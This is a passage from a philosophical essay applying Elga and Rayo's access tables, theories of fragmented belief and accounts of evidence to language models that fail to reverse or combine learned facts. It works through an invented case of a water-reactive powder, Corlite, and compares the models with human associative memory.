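The table, together with an agent's desires, predicts what the agent will do if it acts sensibly on the information in the relevant row. A row can be for a task as well as a question. Elga and Rayo discuss a patient with a visual disorder who cannot say at what angle a slot is cut, or hold a card at the same angle, but who turns the card correctly when she posts it through the slot. Her table has the slot's angle in the row for posting the card and nothing in the row for holding it at the slot's angle.

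Information can have an entry in the table even if the agent doesn't hold it in explicit form. Elga and Rayo borrow a comparison with buying books, in which a customer who only wants fast delivery doesn't care whether the seller takes a copy from a warehouse or prints one when the order arrives. This view suits language models, in which a fact exists only as a disposition to produce certain text after certain cues. Elga and Rayo also allow the information to be false, so an entry is not necessarily something the agent knows.

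### Why plain belief cannot describe Jack

One might hope to do without the left-hand column and simply list what Jack believes. Elga and Rayo test this with two questions that ask Jack to fill in a blank:

- The person in flat ____ is named "Beatrice Ogden".
- The person in flat 23-H is named "____".

On the simple view, someone who believes a claim can fill in any blank in it. Jack should therefore be able to answer both questions if he believes that the person in 23-H is named Beatrice Ogden, and neither if he doesn't. But he can answer only the question that gives him the name, so both predictions are wrong.

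If a defender of the simple view says that Jack believes the claim when he faces one question and not when he faces the other, belief becomes relative to an elicitation condition, as it is in the access table. The defender could instead say that Jack has no belief until someone mentions Beatrice Ogden, and acquires it then. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack's mind beforehand explains why the answer comes so easily. If the explanation is that he has a memory that becomes a belief when he recalls it, then a full description of his mind must include which memories he can recall in which conditions, which is the same information an access table contains.

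Calling him confused would not help either, as another of their cases shows. A witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. A different witness does the opposite. Both are confused about whether the man they saw had a beard, and both could be said to believe that he did and that he didn't. We can distinguish the two witnesses only by linking each belief to a task.

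Elga and Rayo also reject the view that an agent believes anything that appears in at least one row of its table, although David Lewis, whose work influenced theirs, tentatively accepted a similar principle for knowledge. Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, report a reason that Elga and Rayo gave in later work. Someone who can't solve the "MT" puzzle has a row that gives a low probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling. The principle would make this person confident both that it is such a word and that it isn't. Elga and Rayo prefer to ascribe a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that people associate with it. On that test, it may be a matter of degree whether the version-one model believes that the drums hold Corlite.

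### Tables for the Corlite model

The following tables for the two versions of the Corlite model are predictions based on the experiments on invented facts, since nobody has trained a model on these sentences.

| Elicitation condition | Version one (learned from name to drums) | Version two (learned from drums to name) |
|---|---|---|
| "What is in the blue drums?" | Nothing about Corlite | The powder is Corlite |
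| "How does Corlite behave with water?" | Corlite reacts violently with water | Corlite reacts violently with water |
| Choosing the powder in the drums from a list that includes Corlite | Probably that it is Corlite | Possibly nothing |
| Fire beside the drums, immediate answer | Nothing about Corlite | Nothing about a reaction with water |
| Fire beside the drums, with thinking | Both facts, if the model thinks of the name | Probably both facts |

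The multiple-choice row is based on the results of Lin and colleagues, whose models usually passed this kind of test only on facts they had learned with the name first. Those facts were about people, and models may treat powders differently. If the result carries over, the version-two model could name the powder unprompted but fail to pick it from a list.

The last two rows show that the same request can fall under two elicitation conditions. The user's message about the fire and the model's weights stay the same, but the model has access to more information if it can write before it answers. Similarly, Jack might come up with the name if he stood in the corridor for a few minutes. Because Elga and Rayo define access as immediate, answering slowly would be a separate condition in his table.

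An access table contains "nothing relevant" for both Jack and the version-one model, and someone could object that their failures are different. Jack seems to have the name somewhere in his memory, and the first few letters might bring it back. For the model, the experiments on GPT-3 suggest that the drums make "Corlite" no more likely than any other name. Elga and Rayo accept that the table treats the two alike, because they intend access tables to be neutral about the machinery behind them. They imagine a bar full of drinkers from different alien species, where two drinkers may have the same information in the same condition although their minds work in completely different ways. If the first letters helped Jack and did not help the model, an extra row for questions that include those letters would show the difference.

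### How finely to divide the conditions

The ease of adding rows is also a weakness, because an access table with one row for every possible question would fit any behaviour without explaining it. For a language model, such a table could become just a log of prompts and answers.

Elga and Rayo respond that a good table has rows fine enough to account for as much of the agent's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description reasonably systematic. They leave open whether each agent has one correct table, or whether tables are models that theorists should judge by their usefulness.

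Experiments on the reversal curse give some guidance on which distinctions the table needs. Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no significant difference if its direction stayed the same, so the table doesn't need separate rows for different wordings. Direction matters, as do whether the question gives options and whether the model has a chance to think. A table with these few distinctions covers many prompts. Most of the version-one column follows from the rule that the model has access to the facts about Corlite when the name is in the text.

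Some results would require finer rows. Golovneva and colleagues' reverse-trained model could name a person from a full list of biographical details, but not from a birth date alone. A rule about training order generates these rows too, because in training the name had always followed the complete set of details. Without such a rule, a theorist who added rows to fit each new result would only be listing results, which Elga and Rayo want to avoid.

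### Fragmented belief in Lewis and Stalnaker

Access tables build on work by Lewis and Robert Stalnaker about a problem with deduction. A common theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, the complete ways things could be that the person has not ruled out. The person believes whatever is true in all of those worlds. If P entails Q, then Q is true in every world where P is true, so the theory implies that anyone who believes P also believes Q. Anyone who believed the basic axioms of arithmetic would therefore believe every theorem that follows from them, however hard it is to prove.

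Reversal is an extreme case of the same problem. "Corlite is the powder in the blue drums" and "The powder in the blue drums is Corlite" are true in exactly the same worlds, so on this theory they are one belief, and an agent with a single set of worlds could not believe one without believing the other.

Lewis proposed that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* reproduces his main example, from 1982. Lewis used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. He suggested that different fragments of his beliefs guided him in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three. Stalnaker likewise held that a person can be in two stable belief states at once, each showing itself in different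 kinds of situation.

This gives a simple description of uncombined facts. Bjerring and Tang describe a person whose beliefs are split into two fragments. In one, the person believes that it is raining, and in the other, that AC Milan's game will be cancelled if it rains. Neither fragment contains both premises, so the person need not believe that the game will be cancelled. In version two of the Corlite case, the two fragments would be the fact about the drums and the fact about water.

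Stalnaker also imagined a machine that takes in two whole numbers. One component detects whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together they have enough information to tell whether the sum is odd or even, but they are not connected, so nothing the machine does can depend on the sum. Adding a third component that receives both results makes that information accessible. The looped model of Zhang and colleagues succeeded in a comparable way, because its second pass could look up a fact about the entity that the first pass had found.

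### Whether fragments explain anything

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that fragments are psychologically real. What people remember at a given moment depends on how recently and how often they have recalled it, and on the cues around them. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may be able to when shown "Sal_". Two memories in the same part of the memory system can respond to different cues, as when a picture of an octopus brings back facts about octopuses but not facts about spiders. Fragments would therefore not match the divisions that psychologists have found in memory.

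Norby then considers treating fragments purely as a modelling device. On this view, people who believe something act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing it is active. But a fragment is active, in the relevant sense, just when it guides behaviour, so the theory reduces to the claim that people act as if something is true when they act as if it is true. Specifying the real conditions in which each memory guides behaviour would make the theory informative, but those conditions would then explain the behaviour without the fragments.

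The weaker claim that people act on each of their beliefs in at least some circumstances is true, but people also act in some circumstances on things they don't believe. Suppose somebody says that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. A listener who knows the tooth isn't gold may go along with the description to keep the conversation moving, and so act as if the tooth were gold.

Access tables avoid part of the circularity, because an observer can identify the situations in their rows in advance. Whether Jack has received a name or a flat number does not depend on what he says next. But Norby's other criticism does apply to the reversal curse. The version-one failure occurs because training on the fact always gave the name first. Someone who knew this could predict most of the table without mentioning fragments, but no one could tell from the table alone why its rows differ. The table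 is useful for describing what the cause has done to the model's information, in terms that apply equally to Jack.

The gold tooth example also has a counterpart in language models. If a user writes "Suppose the blue drums contain sand", the model will probably answer as if they do. An entry in one row is therefore weak evidence that a model believes the information.

### When nothing is missing from the fragment

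Bjerring and Tang accept for the sake of argument that minds have fragments, but argue that fragments still don't solve the problem of deduction. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so it contains everything that follows from its contents. If a fragment contains a few premises and the rules of inference needed to reason from them, the agent knows in that fragment every conclusion the rules allow, including those that only a very long proof would reach.

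The same difficulty affects a later version of Elga and Rayo's theory, in which each row of a table holds a set of probabilities. They want an agent to respect obvious entailments but be able to miss others. Suppose that S1 obviously entails S2, that S2 obviously entails S3, and that one row respects both entailments. In that row S2 must be at least as probable as S1, and S3 at least as probable as S2, so S3 is at least as probable as S1. The row therefore also respects the entailment from S1 to S3, even if that entailment is not obvious. The same holds for a chain of any length.

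A defender could break the chain by putting each premise in its own fragment. Bjerring and Tang think this goes too far, because such an agent might miss even the simplest inferences, and ordinary people do not seem to be like that. Elga and Rayo could instead say that the row covers only sentences the agent is attending to. But if the agent is attending to S1, to S2 and to the rule for joining sentences with "and", it is hard to see why it would not also be attending to "S2 and (S1 and S2)".

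Balesni and colleagues found something close to the extreme division that seems implausible for people. Their fine-tuned models recalled separate facts but could not combine them immediately. Bjerring and Tang's reply depends on an ability to make simple inferences, which the models lacked in that condition, so it does little to weaken a fragmented description of version two.

Their argument is stronger where a model is given both facts and still fails, as often happened in the experiments with birth years. It would be odd to say that the facts lay in different fragments when both were in the same short prompt.

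Schwarz had made a similar objection using chess in a 2004 blog post, *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*. A weak player knows the rules and can see the position, which together entail that one move is better than another, but he plays the worse one. If fragmentation explained the mistake, the fragment he used to choose would have to lack either the rules or the position. Schwarz rejects this because the player took both into account. A reader replied that a bad player simply doesn't look enough moves ahead. Schwarz answered that the rules and the position already entail which move is better, so looking ahead adds no information, and a theory of separate fragments can't use it to explain the mistake.

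In a later post, *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes a chess player who allows a checkmate in two moves. Every step in an explanation of the mistake would be something the player already knew. Schwarz calls the player's problem "one of access, not ignorance". He adds that people can often put together two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. The versions of fragmentation he knows do not predict this.

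Language models also do worse as the number of facts grows, as Gemini 3 Pro did on Greenblatt's questions. Filler tokens raised its scores without giving it new information. Adding a row to the model's table for questions with filler tokens would not explain the improvement.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* instead defends explaining failures of access by how a system processes what it has stored. For example, a machine might test whether one formula entails another by applying a rule until it reaches the second formula or runs out of time. It might get from S1 to S2 in time, and from S2 to S3, but not from S1 to S3. A fragment that respected the two shorter entailments would also have to respect the longer one, whereas a machine with a time limit can miss it. This resembles Zhang and colleagues' account of two-hop failure, in which the forward pass reaches the bridge entity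 only after the layers that could look up the next fact.

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also defines access in a way that keeps the most useful part of Elga and Rayo's account. A system has access to information in a given condition, for the purpose of a given behaviour, if it is disposed to make that behaviour depend on the information in that condition. A system can therefore contain information it does not have access to. In Stalnaker's machine with the third component, one part detects that the first number is even, but the final output depends only on the sum. Similarly, if the Corlite model in version two represents "Corlite" in its middle layers and still answers "water", the model contains the name, but its choice between water and foam does not depend on the name.

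Elga and Rayo's original tables work well for reversal, because there is only one fact and the tables need only show which cues elicit it. For uncombined facts, the tables still describe well what a model can use and when. But we have to drop the assumption that each row contains every consequence of its contents, and the explanation has to come from the model's processing.

### How human memory compares

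Jack is an invented person, and few people's memories are as one-way as a fine-tuned model's. Berglund and colleagues note that people find it harder to recall the alphabet or a memorised poem backwards, and they cite psychological studies that found the same for other sequences. But they know of no human result as extreme as the models' failure. A person who needs the letter before Q can also start at M and recite forwards, which is slow but works.

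People recall pairs of words differently from sequences. In a typical experiment, people study pairs such as "baker" and "mountain", then see one word and try to recall the other. Kahana and Caplan (2002), in *Associative asymmetry in probed recall of series lists*, report that people recall the left-hand word from the right-hand one about as accurately as the other way round, but do better in the forward direction with groups of three words or longer lists.

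Kahana's *Associative symmetry and memory theory* compares psychologists' two main explanations of how people store a pair of words. Under the independent association hypothesis, a person forms a separate link in each direction, and one link can be stronger than the other. Under the associative symmetry hypothesis, the person blends the two words into a single unit, which either word can bring back.

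Equal accuracy in both directions does not show whether people store a pair as a single unit or as two separate links, since two links could happen to be equally strong. A better test is whether people who succeed on a pair in one direction also succeed on it in the other. Caplan and colleagues (2006) report that the two results agree nearly as closely as when the experimenter tests the same direction twice, which favours a single unit. Aenugu and Huber warn that this agreement can mislead, because people with good memories tend to do well on both tests, and people tend to get easy pairs right in both directions, even if the links are separate.

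Pairs of words with related meanings seem to be an exception. In the experiments in *The effect of semantic relatedness on associative asymmetry in memory*, people studied 30 related and 30 unrelated pairs in one list and then took up to eight rounds of tests. For the related pairs, the forward and backward associations could change separately. The Psychonomic Society's *Why we don't serve "cheese and macaroni"* similarly reports that, in work by Popov and colleagues, people remembered separate forward and backward connections between related words and could strengthen each to a different degree.

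This is closer to what Coda-Forno and colleagues found in repaired models, which seemed to store the forward and reverse directions of a fact as separate entries. But people appear to form both connections from studying a pair, whereas the models needed training that made them produce each side. The comparison is imperfect because the pairs in these experiments appear side by side and people may expect questions in either direction, while a fine-tuned model processes a sentence in one order. A list that people learn in order is a closer match. People do better on such lists in the forward direction, but the gap is far smaller than in fine-tuned models, which fail completely in reverse.

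## Arguments for and against counting the unintegrated fact as evidence

An access table records what the Corlite model can use when a user reports the fire, but not whether the fact it failed to use is part of its evidence.

For version one of the case, the argument that it does has three premises:

1. The model knows that Corlite is the powder in the blue drums at Site 7.
2. "The powder in the blue drums at Site 7 is Corlite" expresses the same proposition.
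3. An agent's evidence includes everything it knows.

If all three are true, the model's evidence includes both facts about Corlite even when the user doesn't name the powder, and the model should have answered "foam".

### Whether the model knows what is in the drums

The model learned a true sentence and reproduces it when someone asks about Corlite. Some philosophers would deny that a language model knows anything, because knowledge requires belief and they think models have no beliefs. If evidence requires knowledge, such a model would have no evidence, not even the user's report of a fire, and the question of whether the unintegrated fact counts would not arise. A more interesting objection accepts that models can know things but denies that this model knows this fact.

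Calderon and colleagues' definition of knowledge, which requires correct answers in both directions, would support the objection. It suits a study of recall, but it seems too strict as a general account of knowledge. Under it, Jack would not know where Beatrice Ogden lives, although he could address a letter to her. Egan describes a similar case in *Fragmented Models of Belief*. Lucille can't name the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music*, but if asked whether it was Gretl, she says of course it was. Most people would say she knew the name.

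The definition also gives a strange result in version two. That model learned the sentence with the drums first and the name second, so it can say what is in the drums but probably not where Corlite is kept. By the two-direction standard, it does not know what is in the drums even while correctly answering that question. If the standard required only the direction that the current question needs, what the model knows would change with the question, and premise 1 would be true in some elicitation conditions and false in others.

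### Whether the reversed sentence says anything new

Williamson, in *E = K, but what about R?*, does not discuss reversal, but his account of what evidence is for supports premise 2. On his account, evidence rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, is what the best hypothesis explains, and is what the probability of a hypothesis depends on. The probability of a hypothesis *h* given evidence *e* is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of *e*, so all that matters about *e* is the circumstances in which it is true. "Corlite is the powder in the drums" and its reverse are true in the same circumstances, so adding one to a body of evidence that already contains the other changes no probability.

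An opponent can distinguish propositions more finely, so that what an agent knows includes how it thinks of the powder. Elga and Rayo discuss such "modes of presentation" and argue that a proposition under one is in effect a proposition paired with a condition in which the agent might access it. If so, the finer theory rejects premise 2 only by including the elicitation condition in the proposition. It also makes expected value harder to calculate, because ordinary probability theory gives equivalent claims the same probability.

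Even if the two sentences express different propositions, each follows from the other in one simple step, and models almost always take that step when the original sentence is in the prompt. The opponent therefore also has to claim that an agent's evidence excludes even the simplest consequences of what it knows until the agent infers them. This is hard to accept in the case of people. If someone knows the spare key is in the top drawer, we would not let him claim that he had no evidence about what the drawer contains.

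### Whether evidence has to be in mind

Premise 3 is half of Williamson's theory that an agent's evidence is all and only the truths it knows, which he abbreviates as E = K. He argues that evidence must be true, since false evidence would rule out true hypotheses. It must also be accessible to the agent, and he takes knowledge to be the obvious form of access. He sees no good reason to limit evidence to what a person currently perceives or introspects. The evidence for the Holocaust, for example, consists of many kinds of publicly available historical facts.

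Williamson does not require an agent to have a fact in mind for it to count as evidence. He imagines an animal that searches its evidence for a certain proposition and gives up if it gets no signal within, say, five minutes that it has found the proposition. He notes that human memory sometimes works like this. The example makes sense only if evidence can be in memory before the search reaches it.

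The philosopher Richard Feldman (not the Fred Feldman who assigned values to Jill's drugs) took nearly the opposite view in his 1988 article "Having Evidence". Perrine (2018) explains in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession* that Feldman called everything stored in a person's mind their total possible evidence. The evidence they actually have is the part they are currently thinking of, if it is also epistemically acceptable, a condition Feldman said little about. On this view, the version-one model has no evidence that the powder is Corlite.

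A case that Kevin McCain adapted from Feldman supports some restriction on which stored information counts as evidence. Sara has a memory that it rained on 3 March when she was three, but she could recover it only through years of training and therapy. If everything stored in her mind were evidence, she would be justified in believing that it rained that day, and she does not seem to be. The case is a weaker objection to Williamson's view that evidence is knowledge, because he can deny that Sara still knows it rained.

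Perrine thinks Feldman's restriction is much too strict. People know how old they are even while they are asleep or thinking about something else. Under the restriction, they have no evidence about their age at those times, so if knowledge requires a belief that fits one's evidence, they don't know their age then. Feldman could say that sleepers know such things only "dispositionally". Perrine replies that if this is real knowledge, then knowledge doesn't require having evidence, and if it is not, sleepers still know almost nothing.

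A sleeper makes no choices, so someone could still apply Feldman's view to choices. But people often choose well using information they are not consciously considering. Egan describes Ron, a character based on an example of Robert Stalnaker's, who plays expert chess while sincerely giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. The best explanation of his moves is that he has sound information about strategy. It would be odd to judge his moves as if he lacked that information just because he cannot put it into words.

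How the restriction applies to a language model depends on what "in mind" means. If it means the text in the model's context, the Corlite model's evidence is little more than the user's message and does not even include the fact that water puts out fires. If it also covers what the forward pass retrieves, the version-two model may have "Corlite" in mind in its middle layers, while the version-one model does not. Feldman suggested that people can think of some propositions without being conscious of it, though Perrine doubts this.

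Zardini (2017), in *K ⊈ E*, rejects premise 3 for a different reason. He argues that some knowledge is not evidence, using a chain of inferences that are probable but not conclusive. If each conclusion becomes evidence for the next, the chain leads step by step to an unacceptable conclusion, as in the paradox of the heap. This argument doesn't apply to the fact about the drums, which the model learned from a sentence that stated it, but it could apply to patterns that a model infers from many documents.

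### Whether evidence must be able to affect the choice

The argument against counting the fact starts from what evidence is supposed to do for an agent that has to choose:

1. Evidence that should guide a choice must be able to affect that choice.
2. The unreached fact cannot affect the model's choice between water and foam.

So the unreached fact is not evidence for that choice. The best support for the first premise is the objection that objectivism leaves Jill without guidance. Telling the model to take account of a fact it cannot reach gives it no guidance either.

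Williamson considers the related worry that people often can't tell what their evidence includes and so can't be guided by it. He replies that rival theories have the same problem, since people are also poor at telling what they are introspecting. This answers the objection, but the Corlite model has a different problem. An agent can respond to evidence without being able to tell that it has it, as many animals presumably do, but the version-one model can't respond to the fact about the drums at all.

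Another reply follows one that defenders of expected value can give to Fred Feldman's practical objection. They can say that expected value is a standard for judging choices, not a method for making them. Weatherson draws the same distinction in *Knowledge* (2024). *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence* (Dunn 2010) considers the objection that people cannot be obliged to do what they are unable to do, and concludes that Bayesian theories of rational belief evaluate beliefs and do not guide action. On this approach, the unreached fact can count against the model's answer even though the model could not have used it.

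But objectivists can say the same about the actual facts, which also set a standard that Jill may fail to meet through no fault of her own. Anyone who rejects that standard because Jill lacks the information has to explain why a fact the model cannot reach is different. The most plausible explanation is that the model has already acquired the fact and stores it in its weights, whereas someone would have to tell Jill which drug works. In version one, though, someone still has to give the model the name.

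The second premise is true only under certain conditions. In version two, the model would probably use both facts if it could first write that the blue drums contain Corlite, and only the demand for an immediate answer prevents this. The same model facing the same fire would therefore have evidence against using water if it were allowed to think first. This is odd if evidence is information that an agent carries from one choice to the next, but it makes more sense if evidence is information that bears on a particular choice.

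In the "dreamt" puzzle, a person who hears the solution may think "I knew that already", which suggests that recalling a fact adds nothing to one's information. But this may not settle whether the fact was part of her evidence before she recalled it. Carnap explains probability partly through reasonable betting. If a hypothesis has probability 3/5 on someone's evidence, and she has no other relevant knowledge, it is unreasonable for her to bet on it at odds higher than 3 to 2. Suppose someone offers even odds that an English word ends in "MT", and a person who can't think of one declines. If her evidence includes the fact that "dreamt" is such a word, the probability is 1 and she has turned down a bet that could not lose, yet declining seems reasonable.

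Williamson can explain this reaction by separating the support that evidence gives a belief from the quality of the dispositions that produced it. If a demon tricks someone into seeing a bloody knife, she may have no evidence that there is blood on it, but she forms the belief through the good dispositions that usually give her knowledge. Similarly, the person who declines the bet may go against her evidence while following the sensible policy of not betting on what she cannot confirm. This explanation is coherent, but we can no longer use evidence in this sense to judge what it was sensible for her to do.

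Ordinary lapses are harder to reconcile with the argument against counting unused facts as evidence. In a story Egan heard from a friend, a power cut turns off the television, and the friend goes upstairs to check his email on a computer that needs the same electricity, then realizes his mistake. He knew how power cuts work, and most people would say that he had the evidence and failed to use it. The argument is wrong about this case if "cannot affect the choice" includes facts that merely did not come to mind in time.

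The argument also seems to let an agent shed inconvenient evidence by making a choice before recalling it. Someone who accepts the argument can reply that the agent's fault is refusing to think, not making the choice that follows. Williamson's theory needs a similar reply. He describes a recruiter who pays close attention only to the CVs of candidates of a favoured race and gender. Everything the recruiter believes may be knowledge, and he may choose the candidate his evidence favours, so his mistake is in how he gathered the evidence.

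A theorem from I. J. Good supports this way of assigning fault. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). With Fred Feldman's values, a free test that could tell Jill which drug is the cure would raise her expected result from 75 to 100. Graves (1989) distinguishes ignoring information one already has, which Good argued cannot raise expected utility, from valuing information one could acquire later. Recalling a stored fact resembles both in some ways, and in either case an agent that refuses free and reliable recall does worse by its own standards. In the Corlite case, the user ruled out thinking, so any complaint about the refusal is against the user, and its strength depends on the resources thinking would have required.

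### Evidence relative to an elicitation condition

On one middle view, an agent has evidence only relative to an elicitation condition. A fact is evidence for a choice if it appears in the row for that choice situation in the agent's access table, which lists the information available to the agent in each condition. Elga and Rayo prefer to put degrees of belief in the rows, and they say the rational actions in a condition are those that maximise expected utility relative to that condition's row.

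Suppose foam is worth 95 whatever the powder is, while water is worth 100 if the powder is harmless and −1,000 if it reacts. In version one, if the row for the fire treats the powder as unknown and gives it a one in a thousand chance of reacting, water has an expected value of 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 98.9 and is the better choice. If the user's message names Corlite, a different row applies, where water is worth about −1,000 and foam is clearly better.

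The strongest argument for this view is that it explains why the arguments on both sides seemed convincing. The model has the fact about the drums when someone asks about Corlite, but not when someone reports a fire beside the drums. Each argument is wrong only if its verdict is taken to hold in every condition. Expected value can also still be calculated in the usual way within each row. Elga and Rayo allow false information in the table, so someone who agrees with Williamson that evidence must be true would have to limit the rows to known facts.

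The hardest case for the view that evidence is whatever the current row contains is an agent whose information is badly organised. Egan imagines a driver whose beliefs about New Brunswick guide him in Baltimore, and whose beliefs about Baltimore guide him in New Brunswick. On this view, the driver might choose well on his evidence every time he gets lost, and the friend who went upstairs during the power cut would also have made no mistake.

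To criticise the driver, we would have to evaluate his whole access table, not just the choices he makes from its rows. Egan thinks we want to be able to make this kind of criticism, but he is not sure that the driver's problem is a failure of rationality. He also says nobody has a systematic account of which tables are better. The least divided table is not necessarily the best, because keeping unreliable beliefs apart from reliable ones can limit the damage they do.

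The view also gets weaker as the rows get narrower. If every lapse had its own row, no agent would ever fail to respond to its evidence, because the row would leave out whatever the agent overlooked. The conditions therefore have to be broad enough that an agent can do badly in them. In Egan's story, "deciding what to do after a power cut" is broad enough, since the friend would normally remember that computers need electricity.

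### Evidence within reasonable reach

The other middle view counts a stored fact as evidence if the agent could, with reasonable effort, use it in making the choice. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* describes three positions on what evidence a person has. The inclusive position counts everything stored, the exclusive position counts only current thoughts, and the moderate position counts current thoughts and whatever the person can easily recall.

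On McCain's moderate theory, as Perrine reports it, a stored item is available as evidence about a claim if the person is aware of it, or is disposed to bring it to mind when considering whether the claim is true. Perrine objects with the case of Ray, a racist scholar whose own studies show that children of one race develop certain skills more slowly. When Ray asks himself why he believes this, only his prejudices come to mind, but he could summarise the studies if asked. The studies still seem to be part of his evidence, which suggests that being able to recall something matters more than being disposed to recall it.

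The best argument for a standard of reasonable effort is that it agrees with ordinary judgment in cases where the other views disagree. The friend in the power cut had evidence that his computer would not work, since a moment's thought would have reminded him. Sara lacks evidence about the rain because recovering the memory would take years. The standard also implies that an agent who refuses to think, when thinking would have been easy, still has the evidence.

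Williamson's remarks on gathering evidence help explain what "reasonable" means. Nobody can pursue every question at once, so people must set priorities, often practical ones. He thinks the recruiter should read the CVs carefully because an important decision depends on them, but a secretary with no part in the decision may leaf through them in the same careless way without being negligent. Applied to stored facts, this would mean an agent should search its memory harder when more is at stake.

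However, Williamson applies the idea to how people should gather evidence, not to what evidence they have. If it also determined what evidence they have, a recruiter and a secretary with the same memories could have different evidence because of their jobs. Raising the stakes could then make a claim more or less probable on an agent's evidence without the agent learning anything.

Version one of the Corlite case is the hardest for this view. One of Perrine's suggested revisions would count as evidence what a person could bring to mind if something directed their attention to the claim. Considering the claim "the powder in the drums is Corlite" would bring the fact to mind because it contains the name, but considering "the powder in the drums reacts with water" would not. A one-word hint would be enough for the model to recall the fact, but nobody would give the hint without already suspecting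 the answer. A sensible version of the view therefore has to depend on what the agent could recall by its own means, and the version-one model could recall the fact only by thinking of the name unaided.

A hint can matter even if it adds no observation about the drums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) entry discusses the view that how confident a scientist is justified in being about a hypothesis depends partly on which alternatives she knows of. On this view, the fit between organisms and their environments became weaker evidence for a designer once people knew of Darwin's explanation. Similarly, a list of powders that included Corlite would give the model a possibility to check.

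### Why different failures get different verdicts

For version two, many people will want to say that the model has the evidence and fails to respond to it. The *Evidence* entry describes rational thinkers as responding appropriately to their evidence, which leaves room for someone to have evidence and respond to it badly. The user's message mentions the drums, and the model learned the fact in the direction from the drums to their contents, so nobody has to supply a hint.

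This description fits the fact about the drums better than the fact about water. The message cues the name "Corlite", but only the name cues the reaction with water. If the mechanism that Zhang and colleagues found also operates here, the forward pass finds the name too late to look up anything about it, so the fact about water is never available during an immediate answer. On a strict reading of "evidence must be able to affect the choice", the model may have the name as evidence but not the danger, and "water" would be a reasonable response given that evidence.

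Version two still seems better described as a failure to respond to evidence, provided that the model could have thought before answering. Thinking would let it go from the message to the name and then to the danger, a route the version-one model lacks. If the version-two model had no chance to think, there is less reason to say that it responded badly, since it had no way to use the fact about water in its answer.

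The views above may not apply to a pattern that no single document states, such as a coin's bias. A model trained on hundreds of records of the coin's tosses may be unable to reproduce any of them afterwards. If it can't reproduce a toss in any context, it hasn't stored that toss as a fact, so there is no stored fact to count as evidence. If the model failed to infer the bias, the fault was in how training used the records, and the model isn't ignoring evidence it still has when it later bets badly on the coin.

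If the model did infer the bias, it may have kept the conclusion but lost the support for it. Perrine discusses a similar human case from Alvin Goldman. Sally read in a *New York Times* science article that broccoli is healthy, and Sid read the same in the *National Enquirer*. Both have forgotten where they read it. Many people judge that only Sally's belief is justified, which suggests that evidence can matter after a person has lost it. On Williamson's theory, the bias would itself be evidence if the model knows it, but Zardini's objection is relevant because the inference was only probable.

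Lost evidence is also a problem for standard theories of how to update beliefs. The usual rule, conditionalisation, gives each piece of evidence a probability of 1, and later updates never lower it. Dunn proposes a modified rule that allows for lost evidence. A language model would need a rule like this whenever training overwrites its record of the evidence but keeps the evidence's effect on its later answers.

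### Which evidence is the total evidence

Both sides can appeal to the principle of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap made famous. As Schurz states it, one should estimate the probability of a hypothesis using all the relevant evidence available to the subject. If E is the subject's total evidence, the probability of a hypothesis H is P(H | E), the probability of H given E.

The principle matters because part of the evidence can be misleading on its own. In the *Evidence* entry's example, a man's statement that his name is Fritz is normally a good reason to believe it, but not if one also has evidence that he is a pathological liar. In Williamson's mathematical example, someone picks a whole number from 1 to 100 at random. According to one reliable report, the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50. According to another, it is either 50 or an odd number above 50. Each report alone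 leaves 26 possibilities, 25 of them odd, so the probability that the number is odd is 25/26. Together, the reports prove that the number is 50, so the probability that it is odd is zero.

Similarly, in version two, only the two facts together make water a terrible choice, so an agent that considered each separately would still get the answer wrong.

But as the *Evidence* entry points out, telling people to go by their total evidence leaves open how they must be related to a piece of information for it to be part of that total. Carnap's word "available" does not settle this either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he meant the total relevant evidence available to a scientist or her scientific community at the time. The Corlite model's evidence could be everything it knows, or only what it can use when it answers. If a community's evidence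 counts, it could even include what the staff at Site 7 know about their own drums.

Suppes, in *Probabilistic inference and the concept of total evidence*, objects that many good statistical procedures leave out some of the experimental data because using all of it would be too unwieldy. He thinks these procedures are common enough to cast doubt on the ideal of using all the evidence, though one could call them departures from it. He also points out that deductive logic does not require using one's total evidence, because nothing else one learns can make a valid argument invalid.

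This difference helps to explain the model's mistake in version two. "The drums contain Corlite" and "Corlite reacts violently with water" together entail that the powder in the drums reacts violently with water, and further evidence could not undo the inference. The step from "few powders react with water" to "this one is probably safe" is only probable, and it is reasonable only if the agent has no better information about this powder. An agent that answers "water" for that reason relies on its evidence being complete, so whether its reasoning is good depends on what counts as its total evidence.

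The table shows what each view implies when the user demands an immediate answer, except where a cell says otherwise.

| What counts as evidence | Does version one's model have evidence against water? | Does version two's model have evidence against water? |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agent knows (Williamson) | Yes | Yes |
| Everything it knows, where knowing a fact requires answers in both directions | No, because it cannot get from the drums to the name | No, because it cannot get from the name to the drums |
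| Everything it knows, where the reversed sentence is a separate proposition | No, unless simple consequences count too | Yes |
| Only what it is currently thinking of (Richard Feldman) | No | No, since it has at most the name in mind |
| What is accessible in the elicitation condition, so that it can affect the choice | No, but yes if the message names Corlite | No, but probably yes with thinking |
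| What it could reach by its own means at reasonable cost | Probably not, even with thinking, because it would have to come up with the name | Yes if it has time to think, doubtful if it does not |
| What is available to its community | Yes, if the staff at Site 7 are part of it and know what is in the drums | Yes, on the same condition |

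## Choosing well with partly accessible knowledge

Whichever view of evidence is right, a model that can reach only part of what it has stored still has to answer the user, and may be able to choose whether to think first. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) use their access tables to build a theory of choice that covers both decisions.

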